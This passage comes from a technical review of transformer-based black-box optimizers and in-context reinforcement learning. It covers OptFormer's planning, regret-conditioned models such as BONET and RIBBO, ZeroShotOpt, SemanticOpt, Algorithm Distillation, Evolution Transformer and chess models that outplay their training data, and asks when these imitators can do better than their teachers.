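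OptFormer can simulate a future by generating more text. It samples a proposal, samples a result for it, adds both to the history and continues. Dery, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer*, published that October, used this in two places. The first was the choice of candidates. They drew 100 proposals from the imitated policy, simulated one future of h trials from each, and kept the 50 futures with the highest simulated result. From these futures they built a new list of 50 candidates in one of three ways:

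- First.50 takes the opening proposal of each future, so it simply discards half of the original 100.
- Max.50 takes the proposal that got the highest simulated result in each future.
- Last.50 takes the final proposal of each future, on the theory that the imitated policy proposes better points once it has seen more results.

The system then scored the 50 candidates by EI as before, using only the real history. With h = 5 on the functions from Google's data, Max.50 and Last.50 did modestly better than OptFormer with plain EI, which beat Vizier. First.50 was about level with plain EI. Dery and colleagues suggest that Max.50 and Last.50 gain from more varied candidates, because their proposals follow from 50 different imagined histories. First.50 adds no new candidates, and a single simulated future gives only a noisy indication of which ones to discard.

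Dery and colleagues also built planning into the score. For each candidate, they simulated 64 futures of h steps, averaged the EI across the futures at each step, and summed the averages. With five steps and 50 candidates, this takes 16,000 simulated trials for each real one. A full tree with 64 branches at each of five steps would need about a billion futures per candidate. The new score did no better than plain EI applied to the Max.50 candidates. They suspect that those candidates already provided most of the benefit of looking ahead, but they didn't test this.

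With Max.50, planning horizons of 2 to 5 trials worked best, and a horizon of 10 lowered performance. Each simulated result is a prediction that later predictions depend on, so the simulated history drifts away from what would really happen. Yue (2019), in *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?*, describes the same problem for Gaussian processes, where planning makes the optimizer depend more on a model that may be wrong, and derives a rule for choosing the horizon at each stage. On the BBOB functions, planning gave little gain over plain EI, though Dery and colleagues did only limited tuning there.

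Max.50 and Last.50 can also exceed the factor-of-M limit, because their candidates don't come from the imitated policy's distribution for the current history. For example, after the two toy trials, a perfect copy of hill climbing can't propose SGD at level 700 next, because the best trial is Adam at level 645 and hill climbing changes one setting at a time. But a simulated future could contain a trial of Adam at level 700 with a better result, followed by SGD at level 700. Last.50 with a horizon of two could then propose SGD at level 700 immediately. First.50 stays within the limit because it always proposes one of the original 100 draws. The planning score would too if it were applied to those draws.

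### Ranking with later models

The models trained on BBO-Pile also learn to predict results, because their loss covers every token. Klein and colleagues sampled proposals directly from these models and didn't test any form of ranking, but they suggest that generating whole trajectories could help such models account for trials beyond the next one.

Ranking by EI would first require a change to how results are scaled for these models. Klein and colleagues minimize the objective, and in live use they scale the results so far to fill the whole range, with the best at level 0 and the worst at 999. This leaves no level for a better result, so the EI of every candidate would be zero. A user could fix this by setting the lower end of the range below the best result, much as OptFormer keeps the levels above 800 free. The models would probably still work, since their training logs contain many histories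 in which the best result was still to come and level 0 had not yet appeared.

In *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes*, Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues (2023) instead trained a transformer to compute a candidate's acquisition value directly from the history, without a formula such as EI. They used reinforcement learning because logs of past runs don't contain correct acquisition values to learn from, and they added value prediction as another training task. Unlike OptFormer's ranking, this approach adjusts the network according to the results of its own choices.

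## Experiments that ask the model for a good run or describe the task

Plain imitation gives bad runs as much weight as good ones. Several groups have tried to fix this by adding a score to each logged run and training the model to predict the proposals with that score in its input. On a new task, they enter a very good score. Training still maximizes the log-probability of the logged proposals, and the model never receives a reward for its own choices. This method is called return-conditioned supervised learning, where a return is the total reward of a run. The best-known example is Decision Transformer (2021), which applied it to games and simulated robots.

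### What a score does to the proposals

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. In the notation for optimizers, it is

π(x | h, g) = β(x | h) · P(g | h, x) / P(g | h)

β is the mixture of all the teachers' rules that produced the logs, and g is the score. P(g | h, x) is the share of runs that got score g among those that proposed x after the history h. For example, suppose the teachers propose SGD and Adam equally often after some history, and 30% of the Adam runs end well but only 10% of the SGD runs do. If the user asks for a run that ends well, the model proposes Adam with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 75%.

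The fraction in the formula is at most 1 / P(g | h). If one run in 50 reaches the requested score, conditioning on that score can raise a proposal's probability at most 50-fold, much as ranking M candidates can raise it at most M-fold. A proposal that no teacher makes remains at probability zero. So the "nothing new" version of the teacher bound still holds under exact conditioning, but the claims about scores may not, even with only one weak teacher.

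Random search shows why. Suppose the range of a setting is divided into ten equal parts, and the optimum lies in the fourth part on 80% of the training functions. Random search proposes a point in the fourth part 10% of the time. But among the final trials that hit the optimum, 80% are in the fourth part, so a model asked for a final trial with no regret proposes a point there 80% of the time. In general, conditioning random search in this way produces Thompson sampling, as training on known optima does.

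*Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) trains a Decision Transformer on simulated runs and describes it as "not trained to imitate" the acquisition functions used to generate its data. The same proposal gets different labels depending on what followed it, so this description seems right about the outcome of training, although the loss is the ordinary imitation loss.

### BONET

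The first black-box optimizer of this kind seems to be BONET, which Mashkaria, Krishnamoorthy and Grover (2022) introduced in *Generative Pretraining for Black-box Optimization*. They designed it for problems where one has many past measurements of a single function but no record of any optimizer's runs, so they constructed artificial runs from the measurements. For each run, they drew 128 measured points, favouring good ones, and sorted them from worst to best, because the proposals of Bayesian optimization also tend to improve over a run. They then labelled each point with its "regret budget", the sum of the regrets from that point to the end of the run.

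To get new proposals, BONET feeds its transformer 64 points from the data, and the transformer generates 64 more with the budget fixed at a low value. Repeating this with budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 gives 256 proposals, all generated without any new measurements.

Mashkaria and colleagues tested BONET on Branin, a two-dimensional function with a maximum of −0.40. They sampled 5,000 points and deleted the best 10%, which left a best value of −6.12. BONET reached −1.79 on average, while gradient ascent on a neural network fitted to the same data reached −3.95. On each of seven harder design tasks, such as finding DNA sequences that bind to a protein and shaping a simulated robot, BONET beat the best point in the data. Its average rank among eight methods was 2.4, and the next best was 3.7. Its mean score was 0.772, compared with 0.840 for CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adapts the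 normal distribution from which it draws its candidates. However, CMA-ES was ahead only because of one task, on which its results varied enormously between runs.

The low budget clearly took BONET beyond its training data. Low budgets occurred only near the ends of the training lists, but the model still made sensible proposals when given one earlier. However, no real optimizer produced the sorted lists, so BONET had no teacher to outperform. It also needs an estimate of the function's maximum to compute the regrets.

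### Regret-to-go in RIBBO

RIBBO does have teachers. Song and colleagues, who introduced it in *Reinforced In-Context Black-Box Optimization*, ran seven algorithms on many functions and labelled each trial with its regret-to-go, the sum of the regrets over the rest of the run:

Rₜ = (y* − yₜ₊₁) + (y* − yₜ₊₂) + … + (y* − y_T)

where y* is the best possible value and yₜ is the result of trial t. The toy tuning run has regrets of 0.055, 0.034 and 0.090, if the best possible accuracy is 0.750. The label before the first trial is therefore R₀ = 0.179, followed by R₁ = 0.124, R₂ = 0.090 and R₃ = 0. The transformer's input at each step is the setting, its result and its regret-to-go, and its output is a normal distribution over the next proposal.

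On a new task, the future regrets are unknown, so the user has to choose the labels. Decision Transformer starts with a target and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Subtracting regrets in the same way easily produces negative labels, which no training run contains. For example, if the user asks for a total regret of zero and the first trial has a regret of 0.055, the next label is −0.055.

Song and colleagues instead set the newest label to zero at every step and add each new regret to all the earlier labels. They call this hindsight regret relabelling. The table shows both methods on the toy run.

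| Moment | Labels with relabelling | Labels when counting down from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before trial 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After trial 1 (regret 0.055) | 0.055, 0 | 0, −0.055 |
| After trial 2 (regret 0.034) | 0.089, 0.034, 0 | 0, −0.055, −0.089 |
| After trial 3 (regret 0.090) | 0.179, 0.124, 0.090, 0 | 0, −0.055, −0.089, −0.179 |

After the last trial, the relabelled history has the same labels that the finished run would have had in the training data. Before then, it always has the labels of a run whose remaining trials are all perfect.

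In tests, counting down from zero worked well at first and then badly, as the labels turned negative. Counting down from 5 started more slowly but finished better. Relabelling beat both throughout. Asking for more regret produced runs with more regret, so the model responds to the label.

Relabelling still requires a value for y*. For training, Song and colleagues use the best value that any run found on the same function. For a new task, they scale the results using the average best and worst values from the training tasks, so the estimate of y* in effect comes from those tasks. A bad estimate distorts the labels. If y* is 0.750 but the fourth toy trial reaches 0.765, its regret is −0.015, and the label just before it becomes negative. If y* is 0.900, the regret of the first three trials adds up to 0.629 instead of 0.179, which makes a decent run look poor. BONET has the same weakness, although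 Mashkaria and colleagues found that it tolerated a fair range of estimates. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* uses the exact optimum when it is known and otherwise an optimistic estimate from the simulated runs.

### RIBBO against its seven teachers

The seven teachers are random search, shuffled grid search, hill climbing, regularized evolution, Eagle Strategy, CMA-ES and GP-EI (a Gaussian process with expected improvement). Song and colleagues tested on eight problems. Five were BBOB functions in 10 dimensions, two were tuning problems from HPO-B (an SVM with 3 hyperparameters and XGBoost with 18), and one was a rover path-planning problem with 60 parameters. They trained a model for each problem on randomly shifted and scaled versions of the function, or on other datasets for HPO-B, and tested it on new versions.

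RIBBO matched or beat the best teacher on every problem except SVM tuning and the rover task. The best teacher was GP-EI on Lunacek, Eagle Strategy on Rastrigin and CMA-ES on XGBoost. On the rover task, RIBBO came second to GP-EI. Song and colleagues suggest this is because they collected fewer runs from GP-EI, which is slow. GP-EI ran on 50 rover functions and the other teachers on 300, so it supplied less than 3% of the training runs. They think the SVM problem is so easy that the teachers already do well on it and a complicated model can add little.

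They also trained three imitators with the same architecture and no regret labels:

- Plain imitation of all seven teachers, without their names, did worse than RIBBO on everything but the SVM problem. Song and colleagues attribute this to averaging over the teachers.
- Imitation without the data from random search and shuffled grid search, the two worst teachers, was generally better but still behind RIBBO except on the SVM problem.
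- A simplified OptFormer, which had the teacher's name but none of the text, came close to Eagle Strategy when it was given that name. It did not beat it by much anywhere, and RIBBO did better.

The comparison between RIBBO and the first imitator is probably the cleanest in the literature, because they differ only in the regret labels. On most of these problems, the imitator performed about as well as the algorithms it copied, and adding the labels let the model match or beat the best of them.

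It is less clear what RIBBO does when it outperforms every teacher. Like OptFormer when it beat Vizier, RIBBO has an advantage over its teachers because it has trained on hundreds of functions from the same family. It was especially strong early in the run, when that kind of knowledge matters most. The model in the random search example gains in the same way, from knowing where optima tend to be. Song and colleagues point out that RIBBO can't have memorized the optimum, since the optimum moves from one version of a function to the next. But RIBBO could have learned roughly where the optimum tends to lie. When they trained it on four of the five BBOB functions and tested it on the fifth, it still generalized well, so the shared location of the optimum can't be the whole explanation.

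### When asking for a good result fails

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning on results finds a nearly optimal policy under three conditions. Enough logged runs must have reached the requested score, the environment must be almost deterministic, and the requested score must go down by exactly the reward received at each step. The shortfall in total reward is then at most

ε · (1/α + 3) · H²

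where H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, α is the share of runs that reach the requested score and ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome. With 100 steps, a score that 1% of runs reach and an ε of one in 100,000, the bound is about 10 out of a possible 100. With an ε of one in 1,000, it is over 1,000 and has no content.

Black-box optimization only appears to meet the second condition. A noiseless function always returns the same value for the same input, but many functions fit a short history, so the result of a proposal is still random given the information available to the model. The model therefore can't distinguish good choices from lucky ones.

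Suppose that, after some history, Adam would give an accuracy of 0.74 on every function consistent with that history. SGD would give 0.75, the best possible value, on 5% of those functions and 0.60 on the rest. If the logs contain both choices equally often and the user asks for zero regret on the next trial, only SGD runs meet that target. The exact conditional model therefore always proposes SGD, which has an average regret of 0.1425, compared with 0.01 for Adam. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which no choice of target score fixes the problem.

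A gamble like this does little harm early in a long run. It matters most when few trials remain, and a good optimizer would stop gambling then.

RIBBO's zero label also violates the first condition. Before the first trial, a regret-to-go of zero describes a run in which all 150 trials hit the best known value, and no teacher produces such runs. The network therefore has to extrapolate, with no theoretical guarantee about the result, but in practice it did so quite sensibly. On one BBOB function, the standard deviation of its proposals was 0.37 of the search range at the first trial, 0.14 at trial 60 and 0.01 at trial 150, so it explored early on despite the zero label. Song and colleagues also found that setting the newest label above zero made the results worse.

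Good runs can be too rare to learn from even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a small problem in which the number of runs needed grows as 10^(H/2) for any target that improves on the logged behaviour. In a simulation, a point moves around a plane where a ring of penalties surrounds the goal, and the logs come from a random walk. Almost no logged run has a positive total reward, because a walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring. The conditioned models never learned to get a positive total reward.

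The other well-known weakness is that these models don't "stitch", or combine the good beginning of one run with the good ending of another. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that a standard conditioned policy can do no better than the best run in the data. This is a weaker limit than the teacher bound, since the best of many runs is usually far better than the average. They remove this limit by asking at each step for the best score any logged run achieved from the current state, and they prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any standard one.

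This is more cautious than RIBBO's request for zero, because somebody has achieved the requested score. But it is hard to transfer to optimizers, where the state is the whole history. Two runs almost never have the same history after the first few trials, so the model would have to rely on similar histories instead of identical ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this can fail. On a task that needed only easy stitching, a network given just the current position did almost as well as methods that plan step by step, while Decision Transformer, given the whole history, failed completely.

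A simpler alternative to conditioning on a target score is to sort the runs by score and imitate only the best few percent. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that this method has guarantees much like those of conditioning. It ignores the information in the other runs, but it needs no target score when the trained model is used.

### ZeroShotOpt and its twelve teachers

RIBBO's teachers included some very weak ones, whereas Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSHOTOPT*, used only Bayesian optimization algorithms as teachers. They combined six acquisition functions with two kernels (RBF, which assumes very smooth functions, and Matérn, which allows rougher ones) and ran all 12 variants on 1.6 million synthetic functions with 2 to 20 dimensions. This took about 150,000 CPU-core hours and produced 19.2 million trajectories, each with 10 random trials followed by 40 chosen ones. They trained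 a single transformer with 200 million parameters on all the trajectories and tested it on new kinds of functions.

Each run has a single label, based on its best value compared with the best that any of the 12 variants found on the same function:

R = √[ (best of this run − best of all twelve) / (median of the initial trials − best of all twelve) ]

Lower results are better. If the initial trials have a median of 10, the best teacher variant reaches 2 and another reaches 4, the second variant's label is √((4 − 2)/(10 − 2)) = 0.5 and the winner's is 0. Asking the model for a label of 0 therefore means asking for a run like the winning variant's. The label doesn't depend on an estimate of the true optimum, but scaling the results requires a similar guess. At the start of a new run, the program places the best result so far halfway up the scale, leaving the lower half for improvements, and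 it shrinks that space as the run goes on.

The table shows the mean scores after 50 trials, where 1 means the optimizer found the optimum. VLSE is a library of standard test functions. The average and the last column are calculated from the scores Meindl and colleagues report.

| Test functions | ZeroShotOpt | LogEI with Matérn kernel | Best teacher on that suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process functions | 0.647 | 0.629 | 0.629 |
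| BBOB and VLSE | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| HPO-B | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.915 |
| Average of the three | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.807 |

LogEI, a logarithmic version of expected improvement, was the best teacher overall. Joint entropy search, which picks the trial expected to reveal the most about the optimum, ranked first on HPO-B but only tenth and eleventh on the other two suites.

ZeroShotOpt's lead on BBOB and VLSE is 0.003, and the standard deviation across five sets of random seeds is 0.003 for ZeroShotOpt and 0.006 for LogEI, so this is a tie. Its lead of 0.018 on Gaussian-process functions is more convincing, but the model trained on these functions. ZeroShotOpt came eighth on HPO-B. After further training on runs from HPO-B's training tasks, its score rose to 0.913, just behind the winner's 0.915.

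Several parts of ZeroShotOpt could have produced the small leads. Besides being given a zero-regret label, the model samples only from the most likely levels that together hold 90% of the probability, which removes some of the teachers' random mistakes. It draws four candidates per trial, predicts their results and tries the one with the highest expected improvement. Meindl and colleagues didn't publish results with only the label removed or only the ranking switched off, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

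The label alone could have only a limited effect. For any particular run, the probability that the winner produces it is at most the sum of the probabilities that each of the 12 teachers produces it. Exact conditioning on victory can therefore make a whole run at most 12 times as likely as it is under a randomly chosen teacher. Ranking four candidates can make a choice up to four times as likely at each of the 40 trials, so it could have had a much larger effect than the label, though this doesn't prove that it did.

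### Passing the teachers or choosing among them

The last column of the table above shows roughly how much it helps to choose the right specialist for each task. A user who knew the best teacher for each suite would average 0.807, and ZeroShotOpt averaged 0.804 without further training. These averages are consistent with a model that chooses well among its teachers, but they are no evidence that it outperforms all of them on the same task.

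RIBBO's results are stronger in this respect, because it beat the best teacher on some individual problems. But each problem is a family of functions, and the best teacher could change from one shifted version to the next. It could also change within a run, if one teacher is better at exploring and another is better at the final adjustments. A model that switches between teachers at the right moment would beat all seven, even if every proposal it made was one that some teacher would make.

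To settle the question, one could run every teacher many times on each test function and compare the model with the highest mean. Comparing it with the highest single run would be too strict, because the best of 12 noisy runs is better than any teacher's average even if the teachers are identical. Neither team reports this comparison. Meindl and colleagues say that the best variant for a particular kind of function occasionally beats ZeroShotOpt, which again suggests that the model chooses well among its teachers.

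### A description that the teacher never saw

SemanticOpt gains its advantage from information that ordinary optimizers don't use. To build it, Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025, since revised) fine-tuned the language model Qwen 3.5 27B on runs of HEBO, one of BBO-Pile's teachers. They ran HEBO on 32,400 functions with three different models of the function: a Gaussian process, a random forest and a method that combines a neural network with a kernel. For each function and each of four run lengths, they kept only the best of the three runs, which left 129,600 trajectories. Because the model learns only from the best runs, the user doesn't enter a score to request a good one.

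About half of SemanticOpt's training trajectories include a text description, such as what each parameter does, what earlier experiments found or a summary of a relevant paper. On those tasks, a language model chose the first five trials, and HEBO, which can't read the description, chose the rest. SemanticOpt learns to imitate both. It also learns to predict the mean and standard deviation of each proposal's result. When used, it draws two candidates and picks the one with the higher expected improvement.

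After the first five trials, HEBO's next proposal doesn't depend on the description, so a perfect copy trained on all the runs should ignore it. Keeping only the winning runs makes the description slightly useful, because a hint about where the optimum is also hints at which of the three runs won. But selecting one run from three can make a run at most three times as likely, so most of the description's benefit should come from the first five trials.

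The table below shows the scores after 25 trials, where 1 is again the optimum. The HEBO column shows the best score among the three variants on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best HEBO variant | GPT-5.4 | SemanticOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing shape | 0.738 | 0.581 | 0.797 |
| Splitting shapes into convex parts | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| Cookie recipe | 0.837 | 0.872 | 0.860 |
| Chemical reactions | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.939 |
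| Simulated robot control | 0.946 | 0.883 | 0.982 |
| Neural network architecture (NAS-Bench-201) | 0.859 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| Gas processing simulation | 0.976 | 0.922 | 0.866 |
| Mixing paint to match a colour | 0.894 | 0.961 | 0.971 |
| Neural network training (PD1) | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.944 |
| Mean | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.904 |

SemanticOpt's mean of 0.904 is higher than that of any single HEBO variant (the best, with a Gaussian process, has 0.872) and higher than the 0.887 from choosing the best variant for each benchmark. It beat all three variants on six of the nine benchmarks, though several of those leads are close to the standard errors, which are mostly between 0.01 and 0.04. In paint mixing, a description helps because a model told that one of the paints is a strong, vivid green can guess a sensible mixture immediately, while HEBO has to find each paint's effect by trial and error.

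Some of the advantage comes from what the language model learned before fine-tuning. On NAS-Bench-201, a public dataset, Qwen without fine-tuning scored 0.956, better than SemanticOpt and far better than HEBO. Meindl and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, had memorized some of the public benchmarks. SemanticOpt did best on the wing, robot and paint tasks, whose data Meindl's team generated.

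It is also fairer to compare against HEBO started with a language model's trials, because a language model supplied the first five trials of many training runs. Meindl and colleagues ran this comparison on PD1, giving every method the same five opening trials from GPT-5.4. SemanticOpt only matched HEBO with a Gaussian process, though it beat the other two variants. The teacher bound would lead us to expect this result, but it comes from only one benchmark.

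Ranking candidates doesn't seem to explain the gains either. On the wing and PD1 tasks, one candidate worked about as well as two, and four did worse. But on the gas processing task, two candidates helped a lot. Some settings there make the simulation fail, and the model can avoid them by predicting the chance of failure.

The description may still matter after the first trials. On PD1, SemanticOpt did better when it also received each trial's training and validation curves, which arrive during the run and which HEBO doesn't use. A summary of a relevant paper helped on the chemistry tasks, and recipes found online helped on the cookie task.

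## Experiments that copy reinforcement learning algorithms and evolution strategies

Researchers have used the same method, training a model to predict the next step in recorded runs, to imitate reinforcement learning algorithms, evolution strategies and human chess players. Some of these teachers learn very slowly and others make obvious mistakes, so researchers can use them to test the bound in ways they can't with tuning logs.

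### Algorithm Distillation

A reinforcement learning algorithm usually trains a new network for each task. The network acts and receives rewards, and the algorithm uses them to change the network's weights slightly. The network may need thousands of attempts, called episodes, to do well. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) saved the complete learning histories of such algorithms on many tasks and trained a transformer to predict each action from what came before it in the history.

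The transformer is trained with the ordinary imitation loss, but its input spans several episodes, and the agent it imitates improves over those episodes. To predict the agent's next action well, the transformer must also predict the agent's next improvement. On a new task, the transformer's weights stay fixed, and it plays better as its own episodes accumulate in its input.

One of the test problems, Dark Key-to-Door, is a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible key and door. The agent knows only its own position and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the key and another 1 for then reaching the door. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and played nearly perfectly in a test of mostly new ones.

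The model's training data need to include the learning process. When Laskin and colleagues trained it only on expert episodes, it mostly failed to improve on new tasks, because an expert already knows where the goal is, so the data contain no examples of searching for it. The model also needed an input covering two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. With 18 or fewer training tasks, it didn't improve on new tasks at all.

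Another experiment used a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. The rewards favoured odd-numbered options 95% of the time in training and even-numbered options 95% of the time in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the upper-confidence-bound algorithm it was trained to imitate. A model that had only learned where rewards tend to be would have favoured odd-numbered options in the test, so this one had evidently learned something about how the algorithm searches.

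### Why the copy learned faster than its source

On the grid tasks, the transformer reached good performance in far fewer episodes than A3C, the algorithm that produced its training data. This is partly because A3C ran 100 agents in parallel, all contributing to one network, and Laskin and colleagues saved each agent's history separately. Each history shows much faster improvement than one agent's experience could produce, because the network was also learning from the other 99. The transformer copies this fast improvement without needing 100 agents.

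Thinning the histories has a similar effect. Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with a single agent for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and kept every tenth episode. If A3C needed 500 episodes to reach some level of play, the thinned history reaches it at episode 50. The model trained on these 200-episode histories learned much faster than A3C.

However, thinning the history can produce labels that the model can't infer from its input. Suppose the source finds the key in one of the nine omitted episodes and walks straight to it in the next one that is kept. The label is then "walk to the key", but the model's input doesn't show where the key is. The best the model can do is average over all the tasks that fit its input, which means walking toward places where the key might be. It will probably start more slowly than the source does in the thinned history, but it explores sensibly,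 and once it has found the key it can return there immediately. A3C may need many rewarded episodes before its weights reflect the key's location.

The argument that a perfect copy scores the same as its teacher assumes that the teacher's choices depend only on the recorded history. Thinning the history breaks that assumption, so the argument doesn't limit the copy to the teacher's speed. Whether the copy is "no better on average" depends on the measure. It collected more reward over a limited number of episodes, but the teacher, which used a separate network for each task, eventually reached a slightly higher level.

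One could thin long tuning runs in the same way by keeping every tenth trial, but the remaining history must still contain enough information to identify the task. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that in-context learning becomes unstable when thinning leaves the histories too sparse.

### Changing the histories

*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) constructs the learning histories artificially. It adds noise to the actions of a fixed policy, with less noise in later episodes, so that the record looks like learning. Models trained on these records improved on new tasks and outperformed every policy in the data. They may have done so by learning the upward trend and continuing it past the last noise-free episode.

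Later work suggests this method is fragile. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried it in a grid world with a cost for unsafe moves, and the model failed on tasks unlike those in training. The researchers attribute the failure to the artificial histories, which don't reflect how an algorithm learns. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a 2026 survey, calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable for this kind of training.

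Copies of real safe-learning algorithms have also performed poorly. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) notes that in earlier tests such copies had negative total rewards on simulated walking and running tasks and rarely reached the goal in a car-driving task. Part of the paper's remedy is a better teacher, which first searches for the hidden goal, exploring more when more of the cost budget remains, and switches to an expert policy after the first reward or cost. In effect, this approach accepts that the teacher limits how well the copy can perform, and improves the teacher.

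### Training on the best action

Lee and colleagues trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the best action for each task instead of the logged action, which in theory makes it perform Thompson sampling. Its performance is limited by how much information the history contains about the task and how closely the training tasks match the new one.

The clearest demonstration used bandits in which each option's average reward is a linear function of its features. Lee and colleagues collected the training histories with a version of Thompson sampling that ignores this structure and treats every option separately. The trained model clearly beat this Thompson sampler and nearly matched LinUCB, an algorithm that receives the features in advance. The theory explains how large the gain can be. Over K trials, the bound on the model's cumulative regret grows as d√K, where d is the number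 of features, while the bound for the Thompson sampler grows as √(AK), where A is the number of options. With 2 features and 100 options, the factors in front of √K are 2 and 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The model can also use histories of very poor play. In a 10-by-10 version of the invisible-goal task, random play earned an average total reward of 1.1, while the model earned 61.5 when given only a record of such play.

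Lee and colleagues also compared their method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, with Algorithm Distillation on the same data. They ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 1,000 episodes on each of 80 tasks. Algorithm Distillation learned to predict what PPO did at each step, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned to predict what the final PPO policy would do. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learned faster and did about as well as one trained on exactly optimal actions. This is good evidence that the label matters more than the quality of the histories. The result is still consistent with the teacher bound if the final PPO policy counts as the teacher.

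*Vintix II* (2026) scales this approach to several different domains of control tasks. But a real model may not work the way the theory describes. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models perform Thompson sampling in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* On a simple bandit, a Thompson sampler only needs to know how often it has tried each option and the total reward from each, so sorting the history by reward shouldn't affect its choices. Sorting changed the models' choices at every history length they tested. When they rebuilt the network so that order couldn't matter, its choices still changed if they replaced the individual rewards but kept each option's average the same.

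They also trained a variant purely to imitate Thompson sampling's own runs. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, its cumulative regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, but it gave the actions different probabilities, so the "same runs" claim failed. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect tiny differences, so the extremely small p-values show that the deviations are systematic but not that they are large.

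### Evolution Transformer

An evolution strategy keeps a normal distribution over candidate solutions. In each generation, it samples a population from the distribution, evaluates every member, and shifts the distribution toward the better ones. In *Evolution Transformer*, Lange, Tian and Tang (2024) trained a small transformer with about 300,000 parameters to predict how an existing evolution strategy would change the mean and standard deviation. The network shares its weights across dimensions, and the order of the population members doesn't affect its output, so one trained model can handle problems of different sizes.

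Evolution Transformer also has a more informative training target than OptFormer. OptFormer's tuning logs record only the single point that the teacher proposed, whereas Evolution Transformer is trained on the teacher's whole distribution. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution and the model's. If their standard deviations agree and the means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.005 nats per dimension.

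The teachers came from four families: OpenAI-ES, Sep-CMA-ES (a simplified CMA-ES), Gaussian hill climbing, and natural evolution strategies such as SNES. They ran for 32 generations on a few 5-dimensional BBOB functions with a population of 10. The transformer successfully imitated all four, which supports the "same runs" claim for functions like those in training.

The copy of SNES also worked far outside that range. On eight simulated robot tasks, which involve searching over a neural network's weights, it had a better overall score than the hand-designed evolutionary algorithms it was compared with. But this isn't a clean test of imitation, because Lange and colleagues used a small grid search to tune the initial spread and step sizes of every method, including the copy. The copy's step multipliers were fixed at 1 during training, so with other values it no longer follows the rule it learned.

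They then evolved the weights of the SNES copy to improve its results on BBOB functions. It quickly got better on those functions but far worse at training neural networks, probably because it had overfitted to the BBOB functions.

Another experiment did without a teacher altogether. Starting from random weights, Lange and colleagues repeated the following steps:

1. Make 64 slightly altered copies of the current network by adding random noise to its weights.
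2. Run all of them on the same BBOB tasks.
3. Keep only the best run, and take one imitation step toward it.

The loss is still an imitation loss, but the selection adds information about results, much as filtering does in SemanticOpt. In one round, selection can make a run at most 64 times as likely as it is under a randomly chosen copy. This limit soon matters very little, because the network changes after every round and the next 64 copies start from the improved version. The teacher bound applies to each round separately, and the teacher can keep getting better.

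The network performed well above random on BBOB and learned to train small networks for image classification and for CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. On Pendulum, another control task, it improved at first and then got worse at both noise levels that Lange and colleagues tried. Selection was based only on performance on BBOB, so nothing in the procedure kept performance on other tasks from declining. The best of the 64 runs may also have done well partly by luck.

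### Chess games by weaker players

Zhang and colleagues proved that low-temperature sampling can remove a teacher's random mistakes, and they tested this on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the moves of human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models never received the board or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

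At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the ratings in its data. The models surpassed their players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. This is consistent with the "no better on average" claim for ordinary sampling but contradicts it for low-temperature sampling.

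Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Compared with ordinary sampling, sampling at a low temperature raised the expected chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

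The method therefore needs players whose mistakes differ. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest spread their choices over ten bad moves, the best move gets the most votes. But if 45% choose the same bad move, a low temperature makes the model play that move every time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the data for the 1500 model had too little of this diversity. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the data with higher rating limits. This fits their explanation, but they compared only three models and measured only positions that occur more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game.

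To test the condition more directly, a follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used a collection of fictional facts and simulated experts who each know some of them and are wrong about the rest. In one experiment, 100 experts were each right about 20% of the facts, so on a typical question about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 gave scattered wrong answers. A language model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

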